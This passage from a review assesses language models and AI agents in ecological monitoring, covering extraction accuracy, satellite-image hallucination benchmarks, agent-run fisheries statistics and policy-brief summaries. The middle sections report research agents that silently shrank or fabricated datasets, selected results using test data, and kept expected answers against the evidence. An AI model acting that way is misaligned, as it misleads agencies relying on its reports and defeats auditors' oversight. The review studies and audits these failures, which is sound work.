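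Some of the gap-filling was useful, which makes it harder to police. Without being asked, the model worked out coordinates for 70 places that the reports only named, and 98.6% fell in the right country, though three were in water. It also replaced "alder yellows phytoplasma" with a formal Latin name that follows the naming pattern of related organisms, but Gougherty and Clipp could not find that name in the report or the literature.

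Other studies have tested different models on other kinds of data:

- *Species distributions.* On news stories and research papers, *Large language models overcome the challenges of unstructured text* (2024) gives average accuracies of 81–97% for GPT-3.5, depending on the task, and 37–73% for LLaMA-2-70B.
- *Philippine land vertebrates.* *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports over 90% accuracy in retrieving records, with time savings of more than 90%. Exact coordinates were less accurate, and results for some groups of species were very poor.
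- *Species interactions.* A review by Mammides, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science*, describes a project that used GPT-4o to extract them from more than 80,000 articles, with encouraging accuracy.

These results are better than those of 2024 for harder material, but an overall accuracy figure can still hide invented values. Suppose 95% of the documents in a test contain the value the model has to find. A model that reads every value correctly but invents one whenever it is missing will score 95%. If half the documents lack the value, the same model will score 50%. A useful test therefore has to score documents without the value separately.

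### Satellite and aerial images

Habitat monitoring relies on images taken from above, which are difficult for models because they cover a large area and the relevant object may occupy only a few pixels. Unlike the deleted-image tests, which provided no image, the 2026 remote-sensing benchmarks provide one and test whether the model describes it accurately.

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors about what is in an image from errors in what the model infers from it. Reporting a boat on an empty lake is a factual hallucination, as is getting the colour or position of a real boat wrong. Concluding from a real boat that the lake is a commercial fishery is a logical hallucination, because the image cannot show that. The paper's benchmark, RSHBench, has 371 questions. Each model must write out its reasoning as well as its answer, and three other models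 check both against the image. An answer counts as hallucinated if at least two of the three flag it.

| Model | Any hallucination | Unsupported object | Invalid reasoning | Unjustified cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% | 19% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48% | 26% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 33% | 27% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 50% | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| GeoZero | 50% | 33% | 28% | 3.8% |
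| Llama 3.2 90B | 52% | 36% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56% | 41% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61% | 44% | 30% | 0.3% |

One answer can have several faults, so the columns overlap. The judges found logical faults alone in fewer than 1% of answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that one mistake leads to another, as when a model misreads an object and then draws a bad inference from it. The overlap fits that account but is weak evidence for it, because the tally pools the judges' labels, and an answer with a logical fault is counted as having both kinds if even one judge marks a factual fault.

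The benchmark covers matters such as colour, shape, number, position and distance. It does not ask models to explain causes, so they have little occasion to invent them. The low figures in the last column are therefore no reason to trust a model's explanation of why a forest is shrinking.

The ranking is also imprecise. With 371 questions, each overall rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the test cannot separate GPT-4o from the much smaller LLaVA. The judges add more uncertainty. On 100 answers that people also labelled, GPT-5.2's labels matched the human ones 95% of the time, Qwen3-Max's 75% and Gemini 3 Pro's only 67%.

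In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) used human experts for their main comparison and divided the errors differently, into object-level errors about things in the picture and image-level errors about the picture as a whole, such as whether it is in colour or what kind of scene it shows. An image-level error can cause others. In one example, a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

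The benchmark has 2,023 questions, some deliberately misleading, such as one that asks for the position of a ship when there is none. Experts scored 300 answers from each of seven models, and the share free of hallucination ranged from 36% for LHRS-Bot, a specialist remote-sensing model, to 69% for mPLUG-Owl3, a general one. Specialist training therefore does not guarantee accuracy. But mPLUG-Owl3 scored only 17% on the type and resolution of the image, against 91% for VHM, another specialist model. An agency that works with greyscale archive photographs would not see this weakness in an overall score.

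Misleading questions matter in practice because report templates routinely include them. For example, a box labelled "location of illegal clearings" implies that there are some. When Zhou and colleagues warned LLaVA-1.5 that a question might refer to things not in the image, its hallucination-free rate, as judged by another model, rose from 50% to 57%.

Most benchmarks for these images score only the final answer, so they miss cases where a model reaches the right answer through reasoning that the image contradicts. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), which shares several authors with RSHBench, deals with this problem. One of its examples of false reasoning describes a swing-like structure with a triangular roof where the image shows nothing of the kind. If an official auditing a report asks how a model reached its figure for forest cover, a false explanation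 like this is worse than none.

The same paper shows that the underlying models are improving quickly. Across four benchmarks, GPT-4o averaged 53.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.1%, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model small enough to run on a single good graphics card, averaged 68.9%. These scores measure only whether answers were right, so they don't show whether the models' reasoning improved as much.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong report

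These error rates may not predict how often a whole report will be free of errors. If a report contained 20 statements and a model got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of a report without errors would be only 36%. But the errors are probably not independent, since a model that confuses two toads will get several facts about them wrong together. The calculation also assumes that the report relies on the ability being tested. A model that takes its species ranges from the survey records, or from a database of conservation evidence, does not need to remember them.

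Low scores identify tasks a model should not do alone, such as recalling a Red List category or counting small objects in an aerial photograph. High scores don't show that a model will analyse monitoring data correctly. A model that knows the status of every amphibian and finds every pond in a satellite image could still mistake a drop from 52 ponds with sightings to 39 for a decline in occupancy. Testing for that mistake requires giving the model the visit records and checking the analysis it runs.

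## Tests of AI agents that carry out ecological analyses

A fisheries science study by Brown and colleagues, published in *Fish and Fisheries* in 2026, tested AI agents on work similar to what a monitoring agency might give them. The team ran each of three tasks ten times with each of four language models, and scored the 120 results against a rubric covering accuracy, code quality and report quality. They explain the design in a Seascapemodels blog post, *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*.

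The agent was Roo Code, an open-source program that works inside a code editor. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again without human help. The team ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and with two versions of Kimi K2, an openly available model. All four date from 2025. The two Kimi versions are the same model, but requests to the second, "exacto", go only to the companies that run it best. Exacto performed much better than the ordinary version, so a test result for an open model may depend on who hosts it.

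| Task | What it estimates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | How fish abundance varies with coral habitat | No agent checked for collinearity |
| Von Bertalanffy growth curve | How a fish's length increases with age | Some runs used the wrong method for confidence intervals |
| Yield per recruit | The weight of catch to expect from each young fish | Both Claude models applied natural mortality to the first age class |

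Each task came with a specification sheet several pages long, which is more help than most users would give an agent. The sheet set out the aims, data structure, recommended functions and expected outputs. A later post, Seascapemodels' *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?* (2026), reports that the best models wrote code that worked well but still had a decent chance of containing subtle logic errors. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs of the same task. The posts describe the errors but do not give scores for each task and model, so they show that these models make such errors but not how often.

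### A check that the instructions left out

Brown and colleagues left collinearity out of the specification for the first task to see whether the agents would check for it. None did, although the predictors were strongly correlated. The models fitted without trouble and the results looked coherent.

Suppose a reef survey records fish abundance, coral cover and water clarity, and the murkier sites also have less coral. In an ordinary regression with two predictors, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the standard error of each estimated effect by

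1/√(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.5 between two predictors raises their standard errors by only 15%, but a correlation of 0.9 multiplies them by 1/√0.19, or about 2.3, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies them by about 7. The formula is only approximate for the generalized models that ecologists fit to counts, but correlation inflates the standard errors in those models too.

Suppose coral and clarity, measured on a common scale, each have a true effect of 0.5, and each estimate would have a standard error of 0.2 if the two predictors were uncorrelated. A typical 95% interval would then run from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the analyst would conclude that both matter. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error rises to 0.46 and the interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the analyst would probably report no clear effect of either. Recovering the lost precision would take more than five times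 as many sites.

The data still give a much more precise estimate of the sum of the two effects (standard error about 0.21) than of the difference between them (about 0.89). An honest report would therefore state that coral and clarity have a strong combined effect, but that the survey can't show how much of it is due to each.

The result is worse if the analyst drops clarity because it is "not significant". The estimated effect of coral then includes the effect of clarity too and rises to about 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, with a narrow interval. A manager who read that might pay for coral restoration when half the problem was sediment in the water. The wide intervals in the first report might at least make a reader suspicious, but the narrow interval in the second makes the estimate look reliable.

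If two collinear predictors both stay in the model, their estimates are imprecise but not biased, and the model may still predict fish abundance well at sites where coral and clarity are correlated as they were in the survey. Collinearity becomes a problem when someone uses the model to say which predictor caused a change, as monitoring reports often do.

### Errors in the growth curve and the catch

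The growth task asked for a von Bertalanffy curve, which gives a fish's expected length at age *t* as

*L*(*t*) = *L*∞(1 − e^(−*K*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L*∞ is the length that the fish approach as they age, *K* is how quickly they approach it, and *t*₀ is the theoretical age at which length would be zero. In some runs, the agent produced an attractive plot of the growth curve but calculated the confidence intervals with the wrong method. Seascapemodels advises researchers who want bootstrapped intervals to ask for them explicitly, because agents tend to use the method that was most common in their training data.

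Bootstrapping draws a new sample of the same size from the measured fish, allowing repeats, fits the curve again, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. A common shortcut assumes that the errors in *L*∞ and *K* are symmetrical, which can be badly wrong when old fish are scarce. For example, with *t*₀ at zero, a curve with *L*∞ = 60 cm and *K* = 0.2 stays within 1 cm of a curve with *L*∞ = 70 cm and *K* = 0.157 up to age five, so the two can hardly be distinguished from a sample of young fish. Much larger values of *L*∞ may fit nearly as well, but values below the length of the longest fish in the sample soon stop fitting. The true uncertainty therefore extends further above the estimate than below it, which a symmetrical interval doesn't show.

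The third task involved a yield-per-recruit model. This kind of model follows a group of young fish, called recruits, as natural causes and fishing reduce their numbers, and adds up the weight caught at each age. All the recruits should be alive at the start, but both Claude models repeatedly applied a year of natural mortality to the first age class. This error is harder to excuse because the models were explicitly instructed not to do this.

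In the table below, 1,000 recruits enter at age one. Natural mortality is 0.2 a year, so e^(−0.2), or 82%, of the fish survive a year without fishing. Fishing starts at age two with a mortality of 0.3, and the fish weigh 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 kg at ages two, three and four.

| | Correct | Mortality applied to first age class |
|---|---|---|
| Fish at age 1 | 1,000 | 819 |
| Fish at age 2 | 819 | 670 |
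| Fish at age 3 | 497 | 407 |
| Fish at age 4 | 301 | 247 |
| Total catch (kg) | 287 | 235 |

Every age class and the catch come out 18% too low. With a natural mortality of 0.5, as in a shorter-lived species, the error would be 39%.

How much this mistake matters depends on how managers use the result. They often use these models to find the fishing rate that gives the highest yield per recruit. Advice based only on that rate would be unaffected, because the mistake lowers the whole yield curve by the same proportion. But a catch forecast made by multiplying the yield per recruit by the expected number of recruits would be 18% too low. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake in a plot, because the curve would have the right shape and its peak would be at the right fishing rate.

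Seascapemodels recommends running an agent several times and comparing the outputs. This can expose errors that vary between runs, but not errors that every run makes.

### One reef survey, two findings

Repeated runs sometimes disagree, and each result may look publishable. In the Bluecology blog's *Paper in a prompt creating a first draft in one prompt*, the author twice gave Roo Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.0, the same instructions and the same data from 49 coral reef sites in the Solomon Islands. The instructions were to analyse the effect of land-based logging and draft a complete paper.

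A planning authority could receive either of the two drafts. The first reports a highly significant effect of distance from logging (*p* = 0.002), with 31% coral cover within 1 km and 63% beyond 10 km, and presents this as evidence for buffer zones. The second reports a weak correlation with distance (*p* = 0.101) and suggests that distance alone does not capture how logging affects reefs.

The two *p*-values could both be real. The first analysis sorted the sites into distance bands and the second treated distance as a continuous variable, and an ecologist could defend either choice. But the first draft's abstract describes the bands as more informative than the continuous measure, which suggests that the agent compared the two and led with the stronger result. If so, the *p*-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

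Both abstracts have further faults that a careful reader could catch. The first describes a fall in coral cover from 62.2% to 48.0% as "14.2% lower", but the fall is 14.2 percentage points, or 23%. The second reports that the cover of branching coral correlates strongly with the reef community. That result is at least partly circular if, as the abstract implies, coral cover was among the data that defined the community. The blog's author warns that the drafts contain errors, including at least one invented reference. Two runs can't show how often such conflicts arise, but they show that a reader can't tell from one draft what another run would have found.

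### When the tools are fixed

One way to limit these errors is to stop the model from writing its own statistics. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, can produce more images than people have time to analyse. *CamAgent* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for this work in which the language model only plans the analysis and writes up the answer, while fixed Python functions calculate every number.

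A test of the AI agent CamAgent used nearly 1.4 million records from the Northeast China Tiger and Leopard National Park. One question asked which analyses the 7,745 records of Siberian tigers could support. CamAgent found 80 groups of apparent duplicates, the largest with 202 files from a single camera trigger, and counted each group as one event. It also concluded that the records could not be used to estimate occupancy because they did not include the periods when each camera was working. The occupancy tool is written to return an error without those periods, which is the right response to missing evidence and does not depend on the model's judgement.

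Deng and colleagues report that CamAgent completed six such questions without a failed tool call. That tests whether the software runs, but a call can succeed even when it is the wrong analysis for the question. Some of the questions also included warnings that users unfamiliar with the pitfalls would not add. The question about tiger hotspots included an instruction not to interpret them as density or occupancy, and the one about leopard movements included an instruction to treat linked sightings as hypotheses rather than as the tracks of individual animals. The six questions did not test the occupancy model, because none of them called for an occupancy estimate. The question about tiger records covered possible mislabelling, but the checks were for missing fields, timestamps, record format and duplicates. Those checks cannot reveal that a photograph labelled "tiger" shows a leopard.

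Agents do less well on benchmarks that score their answers. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland and Velázquez, 2026) also gave models a fixed set of tools, and tested them on 93 environmental mapping tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 60.8%, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 56.3% at less than a tenth of the cost. No other model scored above 51%. These averages were 25 to 35 points lower than those reported on general mapping benchmarks, so an agency should be wary of choosing an agent by its general scores.

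Language models can write an incorrect program even from a complete specification. In a February 2026 study, researchers had language models turn a written description of a simulation into Python code, then compared each version's behaviour with that of a validated original. GPT-4.1 consistently produced faithful versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so less reliably. Some programs ran but did not reproduce the original's behaviour. The researchers detected this by comparing them with the original, but a team analysing this year's survey has no validated original to compare with.

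*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts the errors models make when analysing scientific data into five kinds: misreading the task, choosing the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misjudging how variables relate, and drawing a conclusion the analysis does not support. Misjudged relationships were prominent in environmental tasks, at 27.0%, and the paper links them to thresholds, coupled processes and confounding factors. In biology, the most common error was using the wrong method, at 29.8%, often because a model substituted a generic statistical technique. Brown and colleagues' agents made both kinds of error when they overlooked the collinearity and chose the wrong confidence intervals.

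Such substitutions are risky with ecological data. Brown and Spillias point out in *Prompting large language models for quality ecological statistics* that these data usually have a structure in space and time that needs special treatment. Ten counts from one pond carry less information than single counts from ten ponds, but a generic test will treat them alike unless the analyst specifies which counts came from the same pond.

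### Undisclosed data in the execution record

All these errors came from analyses that the agents actually ran. Checking whether a report describes its own analysis truthfully requires comparing the report with the execution record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) made this comparison in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper.

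The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. Each item was a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. The systems had to develop a method that learned the rule from examples. They then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels and score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean that the system had either seen the test answers or tested itself on something else.

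Neither system looked at the answers. But the code showed that The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset in five of its 20 runs, and it reported accuracy between 97% and 100% in four of those five. Agent Laboratory did one or the other in two of its 20 runs. Neither of the papers from those two runs disclosed this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

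A monitoring agent that did this would have fitted its trend to invented counts, or to half of the sites, and described the result as coming from the full survey. The researchers could spot the suspicious runs because they knew the highest score an agent could get honestly. That check wouldn't work for a frog survey, because nobody knows in advance how many ponds hold frogs.

The work reached a wider public when Shah presented it at a research integrity conference in Vancouver on 6 May 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, the Chinese version of a news story in *Science*, describes the behaviour as fabricating data and "p-hacking", or running an analysis many times and reporting only the best result. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told Jones that the findings deserve serious attention. According to NDTV's *New study claims AI agents may be skilled researchers*,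 the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. Luo and colleagues are more guarded in the paper itself. In one case, Agent Laboratory's log lists faster training or prototyping as the reason for the made-up dataset. For The AI Scientist v2, they suggest that the system's internal feedback favours quick ways to a high score.

A separate experiment provided the evidence for selective reporting. Each system has a scoring step that picks which of several candidate experiments to take further. The researchers gave it five candidates whose results on the test data agreed with their results in training, and then the same five with the test results reversed. The choice should not have changed, because using test results to choose a method makes the method look more accurate than it is. With the test results reversed, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate that had done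 worst in training 49% of the time, up from 0% when the results agreed. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

The equivalent in ecology is to try many models and report the one with a significant trend. If no trend exists and an agent runs ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one is significant is about 40%. An agent can run ten models in minutes, and if it reports only one, the other nine will appear only in the execution record.

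### How well auditors catch the faults

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help in detecting faults. They asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of fault in research projects from the two systems: the choice of an easy benchmark, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. Half the projects in each set had the fault. With the paper alone, the model caught 47% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound ones, which is close to chance. With the logs and code as well, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%.

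Faults may be rarer in practice than in a test where half the projects have one. The next table applies the same rates to 100 reports, ten of them faulty.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged, out of 10 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Sound reports flagged, out of 90 | 39.9 | 27.0 |
| Share of flagged reports that are faulty | 11% | 22% |

The reports flagged by the auditor with only the paper are barely more likely to be bad than reports picked at random, of which 10% would be bad. The auditor with the full record more than doubles that rate, but an agency would still have to investigate 35 reports to find eight bad ones. Investigating them may be worthwhile before a decision about a quarry, where a false alarm takes a few hours of an analyst's time.

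The 78% could also be too high. Leaked data and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted these faults by hand and, for the leaks, changed the logs to match. Real faults may leave less obvious traces, or none if the agent does not log the step. Selective reporting was the hardest fault to catch even with the full record, at 67%. The auditor was a small model from 2025, though, and a stronger one might well do better.

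The form of the record matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) sets up an audit with deliberately inserted errors, using the same auditor for 50 claims from each of three research agents. One agent, Kosmos, supplies a separate package for each line of work, with the notebooks it ran and the files it made. Another, a plain coding agent, accumulates logs, code, data and figures in one large folder. An agency that asks a contractor for "the execution record" might get either, and the second would take far longer to check.

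Other audits describe similar behaviour:

- *Placeholder data.* *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes logs in which agents whose code had failed generated synthetic data and went on to report results as if the analysis had worked.
- *Quiet downsizing.* *Beyond Execution* (2026), by Lezhi Yu and colleagues, uses the term "methodological hallucination" for cases where the code runs but does not support the conclusion. In one pattern, agents silently shrink the dataset. In another, they replace a component that should learn from data with one that looks up the answer.
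- *Best of many runs.* A review in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) includes a test in which agents made many near-identical runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the improper selection.

*Beyond fabrication* is about misattributed numbers, which a simple search of the logs could miss. If a report gives one valley's occupancy estimate as another's, the number will still be in the logs, so the auditor has to check which analysis produced it.

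All of these audits come from machine learning or general scientific work, and none measures how often an agent would invent wildlife counts.

### Evidence that agents see and disregard

An agent can also run the right analysis, record it truthfully, and then ignore the result. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests for this by editing the data behind benchmark questions. One version of each question keeps the evidence for the expected answer, another removes it, and a third reverses it so that it supports a different answer.

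The Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was removed. In some runs, an agent reported that the data did not support an answer but gave the expected answer anyway. When the evidence was reversed, the agent followed it in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. These percentages are rough because the results for Claude come from 18 tasks in one benchmark and four in another, each run three times.

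The form of the test may explain part of this, because a benchmark requires an answer. An agent that notes the lack of evidence before choosing one has been more honest than its score suggests. But monitoring reports also separate caveats from results. If the caveat is on page 40 and the summary table says "declining", most readers will see only the table. Reversed evidence is more worrying. People expect logging to harm forest birds, so an agent that sticks to the expected answer could report harm from a survey in which the birds did better in the logged forest, concealing the kind of surprising result that monitoring is meant to find.

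*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) examines how an agent gets from evidence to a conclusion. The researchers labelled the steps in its work as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief. An agent that planned its own work devoted 83% of its steps to tests and none to stating how the results changed its view, so a reader could not easily trace which result had led to which conclusion. When the researchers required it to link each change of belief to a particular piece of evidence, it did so. Without that requirement, the agent may still have used its results but not recorded how.

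*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels agents' reasoning from their logs, and its coding rules require an exact quotation for every label except one. The exception applies when an agent's actions imply that it has settled on an answer without enough evidence and refuses to revise it. This behaviour matters most for a monitoring report, but identifying it also depends most on the auditor's judgement.

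### How often people skip the same steps

Brown and colleagues tested only agents, so their results can't show whether a person given the same data would have done better. Seascapemodels describes checking for collinearity as standard practice, but ecologists don't always follow standard practice. For example, most of the articles in Kellner and Swihart's review did not address imperfect detection. Any carelessness in the agents' analyses may partly reflect the literature they learned from, which is often careless too.

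That comparison is loose because it concerns a different check and counts only the checks people reported, whereas Brown and colleagues could see everything the agents ran. An ecologist may look at a plot of two predictors, see no problem and never mention it. Published articles therefore probably make people look more careless than they are.

A social science study compared people and AI more directly by having teams try to reproduce published results. Human-only teams succeeded 94% of the time, human teams with AI help 91%, and AI-led teams 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the human teams with AI help. The researchers regard the AI-led result as a lower bound on what the technology can do. Reproducing a published result is also easier to check than a new survey analysis, because the expected answer is already known.

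Human mistakes in ecological models have already affected decisions, including some about invasive species, as Seascapemodels notes. Agents may change how these mistakes are distributed. Different analysts forget different things, so a second analyst may notice what the first one missed. If 50 agencies use the same AI model and it never checks for collinearity unless told to, all 50 reports will have the same gap, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

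### Newer models

The models in Brown and colleagues' test are now several versions old, and agents have become much better at long software tasks, so current models probably make fewer errors overall. But there is some evidence that errors of scientific logic are declining more slowly than coding errors. According to Seascapemodels, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as Sonnet 4.0 on scientific logic but made different mistakes. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* reports a similar pattern across models. The better ones misread fewer tasks and chose fewer wrong variables, but wrong methods and misjudged relationships persisted.

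Recent case studies of scientific software fit this pattern. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a rewritten genetics program whose main computing step ran 98.6 times faster, with more accurate results. Developers could measure these improvements against the old program. Across the case studies, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence.

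Brown and colleagues have published their specification sheets, scoring rubrics and code, so anyone can run the same three tasks on a current model. The collinearity task would need to be disguised, because a model released after the paper may have been trained on text revealing that the task is a trap.

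## Tests of policy summaries and of the people who read them

A model can turn a sound analysis into an unsupported recommendation when it condenses the analysis for officials who will not read the original. For example, a survey might find frogs in a smaller share of ponds near roads than in ponds farther away. Each wording in the table below differs only slightly from the one above it, but it needs evidence the survey did not collect.

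| Wording | What changed | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025, frogs occupied a smaller share of the surveyed ponds near roads than of those farther away | Nothing | The survey itself |
| Frogs are less common in ponds near roads | One survey became a general rule | Surveys from other years and regions |
| Roads reduce frog populations | A pattern became a cause | A comparison that rules out other differences between the ponds, such as farm pollution |
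| Planners should keep new roads 500 m from ponds | A cause became advice | Evidence that 500 m is enough and that the benefit justifies the cost |

### Broader claims than the source makes

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden a study's conclusions. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For the 100 medical abstracts, the table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion.

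| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the instruction, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

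The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with expert digests from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The digests were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times" as likely as the digests to contain a broad conclusion, but this is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in rates. For instance, if 40% of the digests had a broad conclusion, the same ratio would put the models at 76%, which is less than double. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models that had done best on the abstracts.

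Changing "frogs occupied" to "frogs occupy" is enough to make a conclusion count as broad. For the older models, under every prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They reasonably argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original, but a change of tense is a much smaller fault than a made-up cause.

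The older models turned a description into an unrequested recommendation in only 0.5–5% of summaries, and dropped recommendations at similarly low rates. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current models.

Work from 2026 suggests that some caution is lost before a model starts its summary. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one model rated how strongly papers stated their main result, and in some fields it rated the result as stronger when reading the abstract than when reading the discussion section. A model that can read only the abstract because of a paywall may therefore start from a more confident version of the finding. Abstracts may also be getting more confident. *SciZoom* (2026) counts hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and finds that they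 fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with models removing caution as they help people write, but the paper does not extend the finding to other sciences.

A more specific instruction might avoid the problem with accuracy prompts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a prompt that tells models to keep hedged statements hedged, for example by writing "may be associated with" rather than "causes". Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt, by contrast, mentioned only inaccuracy in general.

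### Policies that the study never proposed

Unrequested advice may be rare in ordinary summaries, but a policy brief has a section for advice that the model has to fill. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on writing policy briefs, short articles that explain a study to policymakers. They collected 85 studies, mostly on energy, climate and sustainability, whose authors had also published a brief, so the scientists' own account of the policy implications could serve as the reference. The format allows four to six policy points, drawn strictly from the paper, with no added recommendations.

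One of the studies examined who would profit, once the world reaches net-zero emissions, from technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In their brief, the scientists warned that an unregulated carbon market could bring the technologies' owners windfall profits and increase inequality. They wrote that capping profits could limit this but might lead to too much or too little carbon removal.

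In its brief on the same paper, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, advised policymakers to consider public or cooperative ownership of the technologies and suggested replacing carbon taxes with progressive income taxes after net zero. Wu and colleagues say the paper states neither. They also count profit caps as an addition, which is harsh because the scientists' brief discusses them too and Qwen3-8B mentioned a similar trade-off.

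Public ownership might well reduce inequality, but this study could support recommending it only if someone had modelled its effects and compared them with those of the alternatives. The language model instead attached a familiar remedy to a problem the study had identified, much as it might attach "restrict further clearance" to a decline in frogs.

Such briefs are difficult to score. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of text similarity, gave one model's complete brief 0.864 and its title alone 0.826. Wu and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the briefs out of 100, with the paper and the scientists' version for reference. It graded the policy section on whether the paper supported each point, whether any major point was missing, how concise the points were, and whether they matched the paper's intent.

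| Model | Findings | Methods | Policy implications | Whole brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-beta | 80 | 83 | 89 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 90 | 88 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 68 | 77 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 73 | 78 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 78 | 80 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 55 | 68 | 59 |

Two human evaluators scored 97 and 91 on policy implications and 87 and 89 on findings, but they wrote about only three papers, so the comparison with the models is weak. DeepSeek-V3 slightly outscored both on methods.

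These marks reflect coverage and style as well as accuracy, so a score of 90 does not mean that one claim in ten is false. Qwen3-8B averaged 80 on policy implications, slightly higher than GPT-4o, but it still wrote the brief that recommended public ownership.

Given a paper and a policy implication written by others, 12 of the 13 models scored above 90 out of 100 at deciding whether the paper supported or contradicted the implication. But all the wrong implications in this test contradicted the paper. The study of carbon removal never proposes public ownership but doesn't contradict it either, so a model could pass the test and still approve that recommendation.

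Training Gemma-3-27B, an open model, on 639 further pairs of documents and briefs raised its average score across the benchmark's 18 tasks from 71.4 to 73.4, ahead of GPT-4o. But its score for describing a study's methods fell from 88 to 67. For a monitoring agency, that loss would outweigh the gain, because readers need the methods to judge whether the recommendations have any support.

### One missing calculation

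*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models play the institutions that shape land-use policy, including an environmental charity, an association of land users and a public body that sets budgets. A separate rule-based model simulates the land, and a person can take over any of the institutional roles.

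In the demonstration, a user with expertise in land-use governance played the researcher who analyses the data for everyone else, using an AI assistant that could run analyses and draft reports. The assistant suggested writing that meat supply had "significant fluctuations observed over the years", and the user submitted the statement unedited. Zeng and colleagues call the statement inaccurate. The assistant could not see the plots, so it could have recognised fluctuations only by calculating a measure such as the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues imply that it did not.

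Suppose that meat supply over five years is 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116 tonnes. The standard deviation is 6.3 tonnes, although supply rises steadily by 4 tonnes a year and does not fluctuate. If the same values come in the order 100, 116, 104, 112, 108, supply swings up and down, but the standard deviation is still 6.3 tonnes. To tell a steady rise from a swing, the analyst has to measure how far each value lies from a trend line. That distance is zero throughout the first series and up to 9 tonnes in the second. To call the swings "significant", the analyst must also compare them with the variation that ordinary years would produce.

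A model acting as the researcher without human help made a different mistake. It judged whether policies had met their goals by comparing the goals with averages over time. If supply climbs steadily from 60 to 100 tonnes and the goal is 100, the policy has met its goal by the end, but the average is 80, so this method would report a shortfall of 20 tonnes.

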